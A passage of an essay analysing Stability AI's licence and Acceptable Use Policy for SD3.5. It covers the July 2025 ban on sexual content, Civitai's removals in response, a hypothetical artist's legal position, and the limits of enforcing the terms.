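Stability AI cannot disable a downloaded copy, which keeps working after the licence ends. The company would have to learn about the breach, identify the person responsible and persuade or sue them. Klyman wrote in April 2024 that nobody had tested the legality of enforcing the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licences for openly released models, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. Stability AI's licence is a different document, but enforcing it would be similarly difficult.

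Stability AI can enforce its terms more easily against businesses than against hobbyists. Anyone who offers a product that uses SD3.5 must display the words "Powered by Stability AI" on a website or in the product's documentation. This makes companies that comply easy to find, and failing to display the words gives Stability AI another reason to end a company's licence.

### The policy at the time of the launch

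The exact wording of the AUP on 22 October 2024 is uncertain. An older, undated version, which existed by May 2024, survives in the licence for Japanese Stable VLM, another Stability AI model. That version prohibited child exploitation, disinformation, impersonation without consent and large-scale political advertising or influence campaigns. It also prohibited sexual violence, but not adult sexual content in general.

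In April 2024 Klyman counted more than 45 itemised prohibitions in the company's AUP. The older text could plausibly contain that many, because many of its lines combine several prohibitions, but Klyman may have counted a different version.

The policy in force at the launch probably did not ban sexually explicit material. In July 2025 Civitai described the ban on such material as new, and it hosted enough of it to have good reason to notice an earlier ban. It is less clear whether every other line of the older text still applied in October 2024.

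### The policy of July 2025

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 July. It differs from the older text in several ways that matter for an image generator.

| | Older text, undated | Policy of 31 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Exploitation or harm, including making or sharing exploitative content | CSAM, grooming, trafficking, sextortion and suggestive depictions of minors |
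| Adult sexual content | Sexual violence, with no general ban | Sexual acts and sexual violence, non-consensual intimate images, illegal pornography |
| Safeguards | No rule against bypassing them | No intentional bypassing |
| Politics | No large-scale political advertising, propaganda or influence campaigns | No content that may disrupt democratic or judicial processes |
| Deception | Disinformation, fraud, spam, fake reviews, impersonation | Misinformation, disinformation, impersonation |
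| Downloaded models | Covered by a general reference to "models" | Self-hosted weights named explicitly |

Some of the sexual content on the list is already illegal in many places. The important addition is "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence", which covers lawful pictures of imaginary adults. Read literally, it would also cover a diagram for a sex education class. Nudity without a sexual act is not on the list, but the policy introduces the list with "This includes", so the list may not be complete and a painter of nudes cannot be sure of complying.

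The rule on safeguards is also hard to apply to downloaded weights. It plainly covers tricking a prompt filter on a hosted service, and it might cover fine-tuning that reverses a safety measure in weights on a home computer. It less clearly covers fine-tuning on a subject missing from the training data, because such a gap is not obviously a "restriction". A hobbyist who doesn't know which safety measures are in SD3.5's weights cannot easily tell what the policy forbids them to bypass.

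The new policy is more permissive in places. A large, honest advertising campaign for a political candidate would have broken the older rule but probably complies with the new one, which depends on the content's likely effect rather than the campaign's size. The new policy also no longer names spam or fake reviews, although many would still count as misinformation.

### Civitai's response

Civitai announced its response on 29 July, two days before the new policy took effect. In its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai said it had been working "right up to the deadline" to protect as much content as possible, but had to act immediately to remain compliant.

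Civitai withdrew all three SD3.5 models from its own image generator, along with SD3 Medium and other recent Stability AI models. It also removed 563 LoRAs and other derivatives from the generator but continued to offer them for download. It removed all adult-rated images that users had made with these models or their derivatives, and banned new ones. Uploaders had seven days to download their affected images.

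A change to one web page had therefore led a major platform to remove content within days, apparently without a lawsuit. But the removal affected fewer than 6,000 images, and according to Civitai the 563 derivatives had been used very little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, released under earlier licences, stayed fully available for explicit content, so Civitai users could still make such pictures with an older model.

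Civitai's decision to keep the derivatives available is also open to question. Stability AI prohibits using its technology to "facilitate" explicit content, and the AUP applies to people who distribute the technology as well as those who use it. If someone had trained one of the 563 derivatives specifically to produce sexual pictures, sharing it would arguably break the policy as much as displaying those pictures. Civitai evidently read the policy more strictly for images than for models.

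### The version of September 2026

Stability AI appears to have since replaced the 2025 policy. On 1 September 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured a version dated 30 September, the same effective date as the new terms for hosted services. The company apparently posted it about a month early.

It is unclear what changed. ConductAtlas quotes six clauses, including those on social scoring, facial recognition databases, hateful content and reporting CSAM, and all six match the 2025 wording. None of them concerns adult sexual content, so they do not show whether the ban on it remains. ConductAtlas has recorded no change to the policy since it began capturing the document, but it may have begun after the new version went online.

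### An artist with a downloaded copy

Suppose an artist downloaded SD3.5 Large in October 2024 and has used it ever since to make and sell lawful, explicit pictures of fictional adults. The artist has also trained a LoRA to reproduce their own style.

In 2024 this was probably within the rules. The older text would have required the artist to avoid sexual violence and not to present the pictures as human-made. In the launch post, Stability AI encouraged people to make money from artwork and told them they would own their pictures "without restrictive licensing implications". That was a generous summary even then, because the licence made the use of every picture subject to the AUP.

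On 31 July 2025 the new policy replaced the old one in the artist's licence. From that day, each new explicit picture breached the contract as written. The artist might well not have known about the change. Stability AI promises in its 2026 terms to notify users of its hosted services about changes to those terms, in accordance with the law, but the Community License contains no such promise. A court might be reluctant to enforce a change that the artist had never heard about.

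The status of the older pictures is less clear. Making them was allowed at the time, but the licence also covers how people use them, so selling one in August 2025 could breach it. Civitai banned new images and also removed existing ones, either because it read the terms this way or because it wanted to be cautious.

If Stability AI ended the licence, the artist would have to delete the model and the LoRA, despite owning the LoRA under the same licence. The artist could keep the pictures.

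This is hard to reconcile with Stability AI's July 2024 promise never to demand such deletions from people who complied with the law, the licence and the AUP. The company did not specify which version of the AUP it meant. If it meant the July 2024 version, a demand to delete the LoRA would break the promise, since the artist's work was probably acceptable under that version.

The more natural reading is that users must follow the policy in force when they use the model. An artist who stopped making and selling explicit pictures before 31 July 2025 would then keep the protection, but one who carried on would lose it. On that reading the promise is much weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Stability AI can remove the protection for a lawful use by prohibiting that use.

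In practice, an artist who worked at home and sold privately would probably never hear from the company, but any of the pictures displayed on Civitai would have been hidden from public view that summer.

### Whether the restrictions are worth having

Use restrictions can influence people even if nobody enforces them. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. This is most plausible for businesses, which have lawyers and customers to think about.

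The restrictions also give Stability AI a legal remedy. If a company sold an app that used SD3.5 to undress people in photographs, Stability AI could end that company's licence for breaking the AUP without proving that the app was illegal. That would be useful in places where the law on such images is unclear or slow. Civitai's response is the best evidence that the policy also gives Stability AI some leverage over platforms.

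The policy's main weakness is that violations are hard to detect. Klyman warns that enforcing an AUP may require developers to monitor users closely, reducing their privacy. For downloaded models, Stability AI would need to see some of what people do on their own computers, and many users chose open weights to avoid that. The policy is also unlikely to deter the worst offenders, because people who make CSAM already risk prison, a much heavier penalty than losing a software licence.

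Pressure on platforms has limits too. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. Users then organised an archive and uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Stability AI's policy played no part in the ban, but people could archive and re-upload SD3.5 derivatives in the same way.

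The restrictions also burden people who try to obey them, including safety researchers. A developer who follows the model card's advice and tests SD3.5 for explicit images has to try to generate some, but the 2025 policy expressly covers research and makes no exception for safety tests. The problem is common in the industry. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

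Restrictions are easiest to justify when they target abuse of real people, such as non-consensual intimate images. A rule against such abuse gives Stability AI grounds to act against businesses and platforms, and it barely limits lawful users. A general ban on explicit content is harder to justify for downloaded models, because it mostly affects people who read and follow the terms, while everyone else can ignore it or use SDXL.

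Stability AI could have avoided much of the uncertainty by tying each model to the policy in force at its release, but it could not then have added rules against abuse it had not foreseen. A compromise would be to apply new rules to downloaded models only when those rules concern illegal content or harm to real people, which would not have affected the artist's work.
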